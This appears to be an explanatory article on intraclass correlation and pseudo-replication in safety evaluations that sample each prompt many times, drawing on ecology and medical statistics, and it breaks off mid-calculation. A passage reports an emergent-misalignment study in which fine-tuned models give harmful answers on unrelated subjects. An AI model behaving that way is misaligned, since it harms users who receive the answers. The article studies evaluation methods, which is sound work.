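# Intraclass correlation and pseudo-replication in safety evaluations that sample each prompt many times

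## What does sampling the same prompt many times measure?

The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies to measurements that come in groups, such as several blood-pressure readings from each of many patients. It is the share of the total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. Safety evaluations of language models also produce grouped data. To estimate how often a model helps with harmful requests, an evaluator writes a set of prompts, sends each one to the model several times because the answers vary, and labels every answer as a refusal or a failure. Each prompt is a group, and the answers to that prompt are its members.

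The ICC of such data affects how far the evaluator can trust a single prompt's score and how much evidence all the answers together contain. Twenty answers to one prompt may be worth little more than one observation. Counting them as twenty independent observations is an easy mistake to make, and statisticians call it pseudo-replication.

### Why one prompt gets different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A setting known as temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the usual formula. With scores y and temperature τ, the probability of token i is

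$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/\tau}}$$

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, sampling picks the first about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. That share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already sampled, so a single draw can greatly change the rest of the response. When an opening that leads to refusal and one that leads to compliance have similar probabilities, chance in the first few words may determine whether the model refuses or complies.

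A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even when the temperature is set to zero to prevent this. At that setting the model always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so in theory its answer should never change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

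Rounding can change a model's output even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, an error in the last digit can swap their order. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models greedily on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, which is the number of requests the hardware handles together. In a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The variation disappeared in a 32-bit format.

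Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives the same bits every time. It attributes the change to batch size, which affects the order of the sums and depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also traces the problem to batching, and treats it as unsolved in ordinary use. Other parts of the software also affect the output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the code that computes the model's attention layers, and the text changed for 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

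Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. With the lab's replacement code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode. But determinism only makes one answer repeatable, and that answer doesn't show how often the sampled answers people get at an ordinary temperature would be harmful.

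A refusal test run only once can mislead. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, testing each prompt under 20 settings (four temperatures and five random seeds). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one verdict. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so a single run could have supported any of three conclusions. It is also easy to underrate the harm from a rare failure. A prompt that extracts a harmful answer 15% of the time looks safe in 85% of one-shot tests, but a user who sends it ten times has about an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

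Some of the variation comes from outside the model under test. In Larsen's study, another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the answers as judge. One of the four models tested, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave identical text under all five seeds at temperature zero for 154 prompts, but the judge still gave conflicting labels for nine of them. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list further sources of variation for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. These include ambiguous task descriptions, unstable web services, timeouts and retries. They counted a run that timed out as a wrong answer, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, criticizes evaluation software for still often treating a model as a fixed function from prompts to answers.

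### Prompts by trials

The results fit naturally in a table with one row for each prompt and one column for each repetition. A trial is one generated answer to one prompt, and fills one cell. A condition is one setting that the evaluator compares with others, such as a model, a system prompt or a temperature. Each condition has its own table. The invented example below has four prompts and five trials per prompt, with 1 for a failure (the model complied) and 0 for a refusal.

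| Prompt | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Failure rate | Variance within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The failure rate at the end of each row is a per-prompt metric, a number that the analyst computes from all trials of one prompt. A report would usually print the average of the four rates, which is 0.5.

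The accuracy of a measured failure rate depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues that the target is usually the average over a "question universe", all the questions that might have been in the test, rather than the average over the particular questions that were. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. If 100 prompts, with one trial each, give a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 4% to 16%.

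Dividing by 100 is valid there because the evaluator has 100 independent observations. With repeated trials, the number to divide by is no longer obvious, and the analyst has to choose a unit of analysis, the thing that counts as one independent observation in a statistical test. The table has 20 cells but only four prompts. If the aim is to learn about prompts in general, the unit is the prompt and the sample size is four.

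### The variance split

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Suppose each prompt's five trials match its long-run failure rate exactly, so that chance doesn't affect the arithmetic. Ten of the 20 cells then hold a 1 and ten hold a 0, so every cell lies 0.5 from the overall mean and the total variance is 0.25.

This total has two parts. The failure rates of the four prompts lie 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 from the overall mean, and the average of the squares is 0.17. That is the between-prompt variance, which measures how much the prompts' true average scores differ from one another. The within-prompt variance measures how much trials of the same prompt differ from one another. It is the average of the last column, 0.08. The parts add up to 0.25, as they must by what statisticians call the law of total variance. The ICC is the first part as a fraction of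 the whole:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{between-prompt variance}}{\text{between-prompt variance} + \text{within-prompt variance}} = \frac{0.17}{0.17 + 0.08} = 0.68$$

Two cases with the same overall failure rate of 0.5 show the extremes of the ICC. In the first, prompts A and B never fail and C and D always do, so all of the 0.25 variance lies between prompts and the ICC is 1. The Wiley Encyclopedia of Clinical Trials (2008) describes the medical equivalent, in which readings differ only because the patients differ. In the second, all four prompts have a failure rate of 0.5 and each trial is a coin toss, so all of the variance lies within prompts and the ICC is 0. In real data, the prompts' observed failure rates would still differ slightly by chance, and an estimate of the ICC has to allow for that. If the model refused every prompt every time, the total variance would be 0 and the ICC would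 be undefined.

The average alone doesn't show whether a model tends to fail on the same questions or fails at random on all of them. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two hypothetical agents that both answer 73% of questions correctly but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. For right-or-wrong scores, an average of 0.73 fixes the total variance at 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. The within-question part is about 0.07 for the first agent and 0.14 for the second, so the second is about twice as variable on a given question.

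Differences between questions and differences between repeated trials can contribute similar amounts of variance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined two language models acting as judges, with 29 questions and 50 repeated trials. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and the other 44.7% came from a judge giving the same material different scores on repeated trials.

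The ratio is also a correlation, hence its name. A trial's score is the overall mean, plus the amount by which its prompt's mean differs from the overall mean, plus a random remainder. The second term is the only varying part that two trials of the same prompt share, so their covariance is the between-prompt variance. Dividing this by the total variance gives their correlation. An ICC of 0.68 means that the verdicts of two trials of the same randomly chosen prompt have a correlation of 0.68.

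### From brothers to patients

The statistician Ronald Fisher developed the intraclass correlation to study family resemblance. An ordinary correlation between brothers needs two columns, such as elder and younger. Fisher (1925) pointed out that this distinction is often unknown or irrelevant, and that all brothers can then be treated as a single class with a common mean. Trials of the same prompt can be treated this way too, since nothing distinguishes the first from the fourth. Fisher also considered larger families, including 100 seed pods from each of 60 trees, which correspond to an evaluation with 100 trials of each of 60 prompts. This report follows Fisher in interpreting the correlation as the fraction of the total variance due to whatever the members of a class have in common.

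Psychologists adopted the coefficient to measure how far raters agree. In *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), several judges score each of a number of "targets", and a target's true score is the mean it would receive over many repeated ratings. The article sets out six versions of the ICC for different designs. The one that fits repeated trials of a prompt is the simplest, in which each target has its own randomly chosen judges. Medical researchers use the same calculation to check whether a measurement gives stable results when clinicians repeat it. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) note in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* that US Food and Drug Administration guidance lists the ICC as a key consideration for health questionnaires. Of these uses, asking a patient the same questions twice is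 perhaps the most similar to prompting a model twice.

The parallel with medicine is limited because, for a language model, much of the variation within a row is real behaviour rather than measurement error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) observe in *Intraclass correlation* that even in medicine some of it may be real change in the patient's body. If prompt B breaks through once in five trials, that one failure is part of how the model behaves, not a faulty reading of a model that refuses.

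### Reliable, but not necessarily right

In all these fields the ICC measures reliability, which is how well a measurement distinguishes the things measured when it is repeated. It does not measure validity, which is whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. A scoring rule that counted every answer containing an apology as a refusal would be wrong in the same way, because on every trial it would pass a model that apologised and then gave the instructions. In a real case from Verma, a model scored 0.08% on a mathematics test with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Repeating the first test would presumably give almost the same score, since the limit cut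 off every answer, but that score is almost no evidence of the model's ability at mathematics.

The ICC of a prompts-by-trials table concerns differences among prompts for one model under one condition, whereas Stanford AIMS Lab defines a benchmark's reliability by the differences among models. A high ICC means that a second round of trials would pick out much the same prompts as dangerous. A table for one model cannot show whether the test would rank two models the same way twice.

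When the ICC is high, a few trials per prompt are enough to tell which prompts in the test break the model, but further trials of the same prompts add little evidence about prompts in general. At an ICC of 1, every trial of a prompt gives the same result, so a thousand trials of four prompts provide only four independent observations. At an ICC of 0, the observed differences between prompts are pure noise, but another trial of the same prompt is as useful as a trial of a new one for estimating the overall failure rate.

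Between the extremes, correlation limits how much information repetition can add. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, with ICCs from 0.50 to 0.93, and the ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. This equivalent number cannot exceed 1 divided by the ICC, however many ratings are collected. At the ICC of 0.68 in the small table above, an unlimited number of trials of one prompt would give as much information about the general failure rate as about one and a half trials of different prompts.

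## Why are repeated answers to one prompt not independent evidence?

The name pseudo-replication comes from field ecology. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) found that 27% of 176 experiments tested for a treatment effect with data that could not support the test. Among the experiments that used statistical tests, the share was 48%. Hurlbert defined the mistake as testing for a treatment effect with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". An error term is the estimate of chance variation that a test compares with the observed difference.

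In one of Hurlbert's examples, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster under one metre of lake water than under ten, and sinks eight bags of leaves at one shallow spot and eight at one deep spot. A month later, a test on the sixteen bags shows a significant difference between the two groups. The difference is real, but it is between two spots. The ecologist can't tell whether depth matters, because the bags only show how much leaves vary within a spot, not how much spots at the same depth differ from each other.

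An evaluator might send a model one harmful request framed as fiction and one framed plainly, twenty times each. The forty answers can show that the two prompts have different refusal rates, but not that fictional framing weakens refusals, because the rates for two plainly worded requests might differ just as much.

### Throwing away the units

The mistake can also occur when an experiment has several units per treatment. Hurlbert invented a case in which ecologists test whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, using two plots of land for each treatment.

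| Treatment | Plot | Males | Females | Share male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 22 | 13 | 63% |
| A | A2 | 9 | 7 | 56% |
| B | B1 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| B | B2 | 97 | 130 | 43% |

If the ecologists pool the plots, they have 31 males among 51 voles under treatment A and 112 among 252 under treatment B. A chi-squared test on those totals gives a p-value below 0.05, so foxes seem to affect the sex ratio. But plot B2 supplied three-quarters of all the animals, and it is the only plot where males are a minority. With the plot as the unit of analysis, the average percentage of males is 59.5% under A and 51.5% under B, and a t-test on the four plot percentages gives a p-value of nearly 0.5.

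Hurlbert called this form of pseudoreplication "sacrificial" because the ecologists discarded their information about how plots vary. Pooling also made the vole the unit of analysis without anyone deciding that it should be, and gave most of the weight to the plot with the most voles.

An evaluator commits sacrificial pseudo-replication by adding up every failure in a condition and computing the standard error from the number of answers. If each prompt has the same number of trials, the failure rate is correct because every prompt has equal weight, but the standard error is still wrong.

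Finding no significant difference between the plots under one treatment doesn't justify pooling them, because two or three units are too few for a test to show that they are alike. Some of the ecologists in Hurlbert's survey pooled plots on this basis. In the vole example, neither preliminary test is significant, with p-values above 0.5 and 0.15, but the pooled result is still misleading.

Repeated sampling is still useful. Hurlbert recommends taking several samples from each unit because they give a better estimate of that unit, but they don't increase the number of units.

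### Later definitions and objections

Later writers widened the term. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, applies it to any analysis that treats dependent observations as independent, whether or not anyone applied a treatment. By that standard, 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* contained the error, and Lazic suspected it in another 36%. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. They found pseudo-replication in 46% of the studies, and only 22% had replicated the right unit. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, say the error occurs when a study has more data points than genuine replicates and the analysis treats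 every data point as independent.

The wider definition suits safety evaluations better because many of them report a single failure rate with an interval and don't compare treatments. That interval can still be far too narrow.

Other ecologists thought the concept already covered too much. Lauri Oksanen called it a "pseudoissue" that stigmatised reasonable experiments on systems too large to replicate, such as whole lakes. Hurlbert replied in 2004, in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, that the term describes an error of analysis and interpretation, not a weak design. He also withdrew a line in his 1984 abstract implying that no valid test is possible without replicated treatments. By this definition, an evaluator who runs one prompt a thousand times and reports the result only for that prompt has made no mistake.

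Davies and Gray (2015), in *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn*, accept that pseudoreplication is a real error but argue that journal reviewers look for it too dogmatically. They surveyed 103 ecologists, who had chosen to respond and may have been unusually annoyed. Among reviewers who had never faced the problem in their own work, 59% tended to reject such papers or ask for resubmission, compared with 36% of those who had. One of Davies and Gray's own papers, which had run into trouble over pseudoreplication, compared the vegetation on the two sides of a single fence that kept livestock off half of a Scottish farm. The paper claimed a statistical difference between the two sides and offered the effect of grazing only as an interpretation. That seems a fair way to handle the problem, and evaluators could copy it.

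A more basic objection is that the observations are independent after all. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the whole concern rests on misunderstandings, including one about statistical independence. Hurlbert (2010), in *Pseudoreplication capstone*, quotes Schank and a co-author, Koehnle, as writing that measuring one fish in a pond gives no information about the size of the other fish, so the measurements are independent. Hurlbert replied that independence has no meaning until someone has specified both the data and the hypothesis.

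### Independent once the prompt is fixed

The objection about fish also applies to language models. Each trial starts from the same text with fresh random draws, and nothing carries over between trials, so it seems odd to call the trials correlated.

Repeated answers to one prompt can be independent if the evaluator already knows how often that prompt fails. The four invented prompts in the earlier table had long-run failure rates of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Suppose an evaluator is testing prompt B and knows that its rate is 0.2. If the first trial fails, the chance that the second one fails is still 0.2.

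Suppose that someone picks one of the four prompts at random and doesn't say which. The chance that its first trial fails is 0.5. If it fails, the prompt can't be A and is probably C or D, so the chance that a second trial with the same prompt fails rises to 0.84. The first result helps predict the second because it gives information about which prompt was picked.

The algebra is short. Let p be the failure rate of a randomly chosen prompt, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the results of two of its trials. The covariance of the two results has a part that remains once p is known and a part that comes from p itself:

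$$\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = E[\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2 \mid p)] + \text{Var}(p) = 0 + \text{Var}(p)$$

The first part is zero because trials of a known prompt are independent. All of the covariance, and therefore the ICC of 0.68, comes from differences between prompts.

So Koehnle and Schank are right about a pond whose average fish size is already known. An ecologist who samples ponds to learn about ponds doesn't know that average, so each fish from a pond is partly a measurement of the same unknown average.

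### A fixed list or a sample

Whether this correlation matters depends on the claim. Jordan (2018) writes in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* that "whether a study is pseudoreplicated depends on its scope", and gives the example of a mouse that receives each of two treatments twice and is measured after every application. The four measurements are independent samples of the mouse's possible responses if the study is about that mouse, but not if it is about mice in general, because they share one animal's genes, age and surroundings.

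For an evaluation, the corresponding choice is between treating the prompts as a fixed list and treating them as a sample. A company may keep a list of fifty known jailbreaks, which are prompts that once got past a model's safeguards, and want to know how often a new version still fails on exactly those fifty. No other prompt is of interest, so the only source of chance is the model's sampling. With n prompts and T trials of each, the variance of the average failure rate is the within-prompt variance divided by the number of answers:

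$$\text{Var}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nT}$$

More often the claim is about the whole question universe described earlier. Another evaluator would have taken different prompts from it and obtained a somewhat different average. The variance then has a second term, which depends only on the number of prompts:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{sample}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nT}$$

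In the small example, n is 4, T is 5, and the two variances are 0.17 and 0.08. The standard error is √(0.08/20), or 0.06, for the fixed list and √(0.17/4 + 0.08/20), or 0.22, for prompts in general. An analyst who treats the 20 answers as independent gets √(0.25/20), or 0.11, which is almost twice the correct value for the fixed list and about half the correct value for prompts in general. A million trials per prompt would bring the fixed-list standard error close to zero but leave the general one at 0.21.

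The ICC is 0.68 in both calculations, but a high ICC alone doesn't mean that an analysis has to allow for grouping. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites the econometrician Alberto Abadie and co-authors for the general principle that whether clustering matters depends on how the data were sampled and the treatments assigned. A paper can even treat the same benchmark as a fixed list in one sentence ("the model failed on 12% of our prompts") and as a sample in the next ("the model is vulnerable to role-play attacks").

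Treating prompts as a random sample is a generous assumption, because there is no list of all harmful requests to draw from. People or language models write the prompts, and they tend to produce familiar kinds. Didenko and colleagues say that their intervals assume a representative sample from a wider domain of scenarios. The larger standard error accounts for chance in which prompts were drawn from such a domain, but not for a test that leaves out a whole type of attack.

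### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard way to express the cost of grouped data, which they usually attribute to Leslie Kish. Let each answer have variance σ², and let ρ be the ICC, so that two trials of the same prompt have covariance ρσ². The variance of the average of T trials of one prompt is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by T². There are T variances and T(T − 1) covariances:

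$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{T\sigma^2 + T(T-1)\rho\sigma^2}{T^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\,[1 + (T-1)\rho]$$

The factor σ²/T is the variance that the mean of T independent observations would have. The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates that variance. Averaging over n separately chosen prompts divides both sides by n and does not change the design effect. In the small example, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.68 = 3.72.

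Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. The 20 answers in the example are worth about 5.4. For one prompt, the formula rearranges into a form that shows the limit:

$$\frac{T}{1 + (T-1)\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/T}$$

The term (1 − ρ)/T is never negative, so the denominator is at least ρ, and T trials of one prompt are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent trials. Running more trials shrinks that term towards zero but doesn't change ρ. The table gives the equivalent number of independent trials for one prompt at three values of the ICC.

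| ICC | 5 trials | 10 trials | 50 trials | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Ignoring the grouping makes the standard error too small by a factor of the square root of the design effect. With ten trials per prompt and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the standard error is 2.3 times too small. A nominal 95% interval for the general failure rate would contain the true value only about 60% of the time.

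Even a low ICC can make the standard error much too small when each prompt is sampled many times. With an ICC of 0.05 and 50 trials per prompt, the design effect is 3.45, so a standard error that treats the trials as independent is a little over half the correct size. Hurlbert reports that Kreft and de Leeuw, in a textbook, consider pooling fairly harmless unless the intraclass correlation is "significant and substantial", but most people would consider 0.05 insubstantial.

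The risk of a false finding from pseudo-replication also depends on what is measured. Davies and Gray cite a study of the effects of logging on tropical forests, in which pseudo-replicated comparisons produced false findings at rates ranging from 0% for tree species to 69% for stingless bees. Within one evaluation, the rate could likewise differ between refusals, answer length and politeness, since each has its own ICC.

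### 6,750 answers, 225 scenarios

GYROval, a benchmark of cultural values that appeared in September 2026, gives an unusually complete account of these quantities for language models. Each scenario describes a situation and offers two legitimate courses of action, one more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or independent. The score is how often a model picks a given side. Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models on 225 scenarios at temperature zero, with 30 trials per scenario for seventeen models and 50 for the other three.

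The ICC ranged from 0.748 to 1.000 across models, with a median of 0.985, and design effects ranged from 22.7 to 50.0. Each model produced between 6,338 and 11,200 answers, but these were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones, roughly the number of scenarios. Even at the lowest ICC, about 6,500 additional answers added the equivalent of about 70 observations to the 225 from a single pass. An analyst who treated 6,750 answers as independent would have reported standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

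Much of this is because the models ran at temperature zero, where the median model gave its usual answer to a scenario about 99.5% of the time. The repeated trials were useful mainly as a check on that consistency, and Didenko and colleagues report them that way. They averaged each scenario's trials into one proportion and used those proportions in the rest of the analysis. Their figures are a poor guide to the ICC of a refusal test at an ordinary temperature, where answers vary more.

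### Ten ratings from one judge

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, by Yichi Zhang and Ignacio Martinez of Google, provides evidence from a higher temperature. Seven open-weight models judged whether a candidate answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times with each of three versions of the judging prompt at temperature 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgments. The ICCs of 0.50 to 0.93 given earlier come from the balanced part of the benchmark, where half of the candidate answers were correct.

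These correlations are high even though Zhang and Martinez measured correct and incorrect candidate answers separately, which keeps the difference between the two groups from raising the ICC. The remaining correlation reflects a judge's tendency to be right or wrong about the same items repeatedly. The judges' own ratings of item difficulty explained at most 35% of the excess variance, and usually under 15%.

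The study also shows how assuming independence affects estimates of a judge's error rates that are based only on its repeated ratings. Researchers often rely on such estimates because they have no human labels. They usually use a latent class model, which treats the correct label as hidden and finds the error rates that best explain the pattern of ratings. The standard version assumes that an item's ten ratings are independent given its correct label.

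Zhang and Martinez checked the results against human labels. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and data set, the nominal 95% interval for the false acceptance rate (how often a judge accepts a wrong answer) excluded the value computed from the human labels. The model also underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42, by a median of 0.31.

So the intervals were both too narrow and in the wrong place, which a design effect alone wouldn't predict. This happens because consistent mistakes look like correct answers. If a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers, with an independent chance of error each time, it would accept the same wrong answer ten times running about once in ten million cases. A statistical model that assumes independence therefore classifies an item with ten acceptances as correct, when the judge may be making the same mistake every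 time. The judge's estimated error rates come out near zero, and the items it consistently got wrong distort the estimate of how many answers are correct. Safety evaluators who use a model to label refusals face the same problem.

Collecting more ratings per item doesn't fix this. In simulations with an ICC of 0.9, the estimated total error rate was about 0.22 too low with either three or twenty ratings per item. Adding a parameter for the correlation helped a good deal. On the balanced data, the corrected model's intervals contained the true false acceptance rate in 90% of settings. However, they were about twelve times as wide as those from the uncorrected model, and on average spanned more than half of the range from 0 to 1. That width is discouraging but reasonable, since the ten ratings amount to only one or two independent ones. On the harder data set, the corrected intervals contained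 the true false acceptance rate in only 57% of settings. Most of the misses came from settings in which the judge did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Gallo, Goh and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses*, a poster for the American Medical Informatics Association, re-examined a study from the medical journal *JAMA* in which a model was prompted repeatedly. They found that ignoring the correlation between answers led to misleading claims of statistical significance and misleading conclusions. They chose this single case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. However, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists pseudo-replication as a common failure in psychological studies of language models, and asks researchers to report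 their unit of analysis, the number of clusters and the ICC.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Averaging each prompt's trials solves the problem only if the prompts themselves are independent. Often they aren't. A benchmark may contain 100 prompts that are really 20 questions in five wordings each, and a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. The variance of the average then has three parts. For Q questions, W wordings of each and T trials of each wording, it is

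$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{Q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{QW} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{trial}}}{QWT}$$

Suppose there are ten trials of each wording, and the three variances are 0.12, 0.04 and 0.04. The correct standard error for questions in general is 0.080. Averaging the trials and treating the 100 prompts as independent gives 0.040, which overstates the precision by a factor of two. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent gives 0.014.

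Zhang and Martinez avoided this problem by taking at most one candidate answer per question, because two answers to the same question would not be independent items. GYROval is more exposed to it. Experts approved 91 of its 225 scenarios, and a language model generated the rest from those, so some may be closely related. Only one pair shared more than half of its wording, and that was an accidental duplicate, but two scenarios can share an idea without sharing many words.

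The models in a comparison can also lack independence. Two of the twenty models in GYROval, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical results on all 214 scenarios that both had answered, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that the panel effectively contains nineteen models. Treating all twenty as separate models when generalising about language models would count one of them twice.

A study of fine-tuning shows how much the choice of unit can matter in safety research. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad material, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether blocking certain directions in a model's internal activity during training would prevent this. The share of misaligned answers was 27.7% without the block and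 zero with it.

The 27.7% comes from 2,100 answers, but Nadaf's unit of inference is the "unique prompt cluster", of which there were 83. The paper's 95% interval runs from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the 2,100 answers had been independent, the interval would have been about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide. Eight standard questions received 50 answers each in every training run and the others received four, so pooling the answers would give those eight more than half the weight. Any sensible analysis would detect the difference between 27.7% and zero, but for a difference of four or five percentage points, the result could depend on whether the analysis accounted for clustering.

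### One trained model per condition

Nadaf's experiment has a further level, because each condition involves training a model. Many studies fine-tune one model on data set X and another on data set Y, test both on hundreds of prompts, and attribute the difference to the data. These studies have only one trained model per condition, even if the prompts are independent and the analysis by prompt is flawless. Two training runs on the same data would also have produced somewhat different models, because of random starting values and the order of the examples, so some of the difference may not come from the data.

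Hurlbert called this simple pseudoreplication and worked out how badly it misleads. A field has 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other. An ecologist sprays one half with a herbicide that, unknown to anyone, has no effect on beetles, then compares samples from the two halves with a t-test at the 5% level.

| Samples per half | Chance of a false "herbicide effect" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
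| 10 | 9% |
| 30 | 16% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 300 | 88% |

More data makes the false finding more likely, because the two halves do differ and the test detects that difference. If the ecologist had divided the field into many small plots and sprayed a random selection, the chance of a false finding would have stayed at 5% regardless of the number of plots. In the fine-tuning study, adding prompts is like taking more samples from each half. With enough prompts, the difference between any two trained models becomes significant.

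Experts make this mistake as well. Hurlbert recounts that Fisher, who developed the intraclass correlation, analysed a potato experiment in 1923 in which only one half of a field had received manure. Fisher tested for an effect of manure anyway, and soon recognised the error.

The remedy is to repeat the training with different random seeds and treat each trained model as a unit. Nadaf used three seeds for the unblocked condition, which is better than one but very few for a formal test. All of the results come from a single 14-billion-parameter base model, as Nadaf acknowledges, and more seeds or prompts could not extend them to other models. Differences between fine-tuned models can be large compared with the effects researchers look for. In another part of the study, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the same kind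 of code with an educational framing, which should have been safer, did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Some of that spread is probably noise from the prompts, because each model's 400 answers came from only eight questions.

To decide which of two released models is safer to deploy, it is enough to test those two models. Researchers need to repeat the training when they make a claim about a training method, for instance that a certain kind of data makes models less safe.

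Researchers can also learn something from unreplicated training. Hurlbert pointed out in a 2004 reply that if a treatment comes in degrees, one unit at each of several levels can support a valid test of the trend. A researcher could train one model at each of six proportions of bad data and test whether the failure rate rises with the proportion, using the scatter around the fitted line as the error term. Where an effect is large, a test may add little. Hurlbert's examples of good practice include experiments in which researchers fertilised whole lakes or cleared the trees from a valley, with no replicates and almost no significance tests. The effects were plain from graphs of the published measurements.

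## How is an intraclass correlation calculated?

A prompt that fails once in five trials may have a long-run failure rate of 10% or 40%. The calculation that gave an ICC of 0.68 for the four invented prompts left out this uncertainty, because it used each prompt's failure rate over five trials as its exact long-run rate. With real trials, an evaluator has to estimate both variances from noisy data, usually with a one-way analysis of variance, which groups the trials only by prompt.

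### Two mean squares

The four prompts produced 0, 1, 4 and 5 harmful answers in five trials each. Their failure rates were therefore 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, with an overall mean of 0.5. The analysis of variance summarizes the table in two numbers, the mean square between prompts (MSB) and the mean square within prompts (MSW). For n prompts with T trials each, where ȳᵢ is the average of prompt i and ȳ is the overall average, they are

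$$\text{MSB} = \frac{T}{n-1}\sum_i (\bar y_i - \bar y)^2 \qquad \text{MSW} = \frac{1}{n(T-1)}\sum_i\sum_j (y_{ij} - \bar y_i)^2$$

For MSB, the squared distances of the four rates from 0.5 are 0.25, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, which add up to 0.68. Multiplying by 5 and dividing by 3 gives 1.133.

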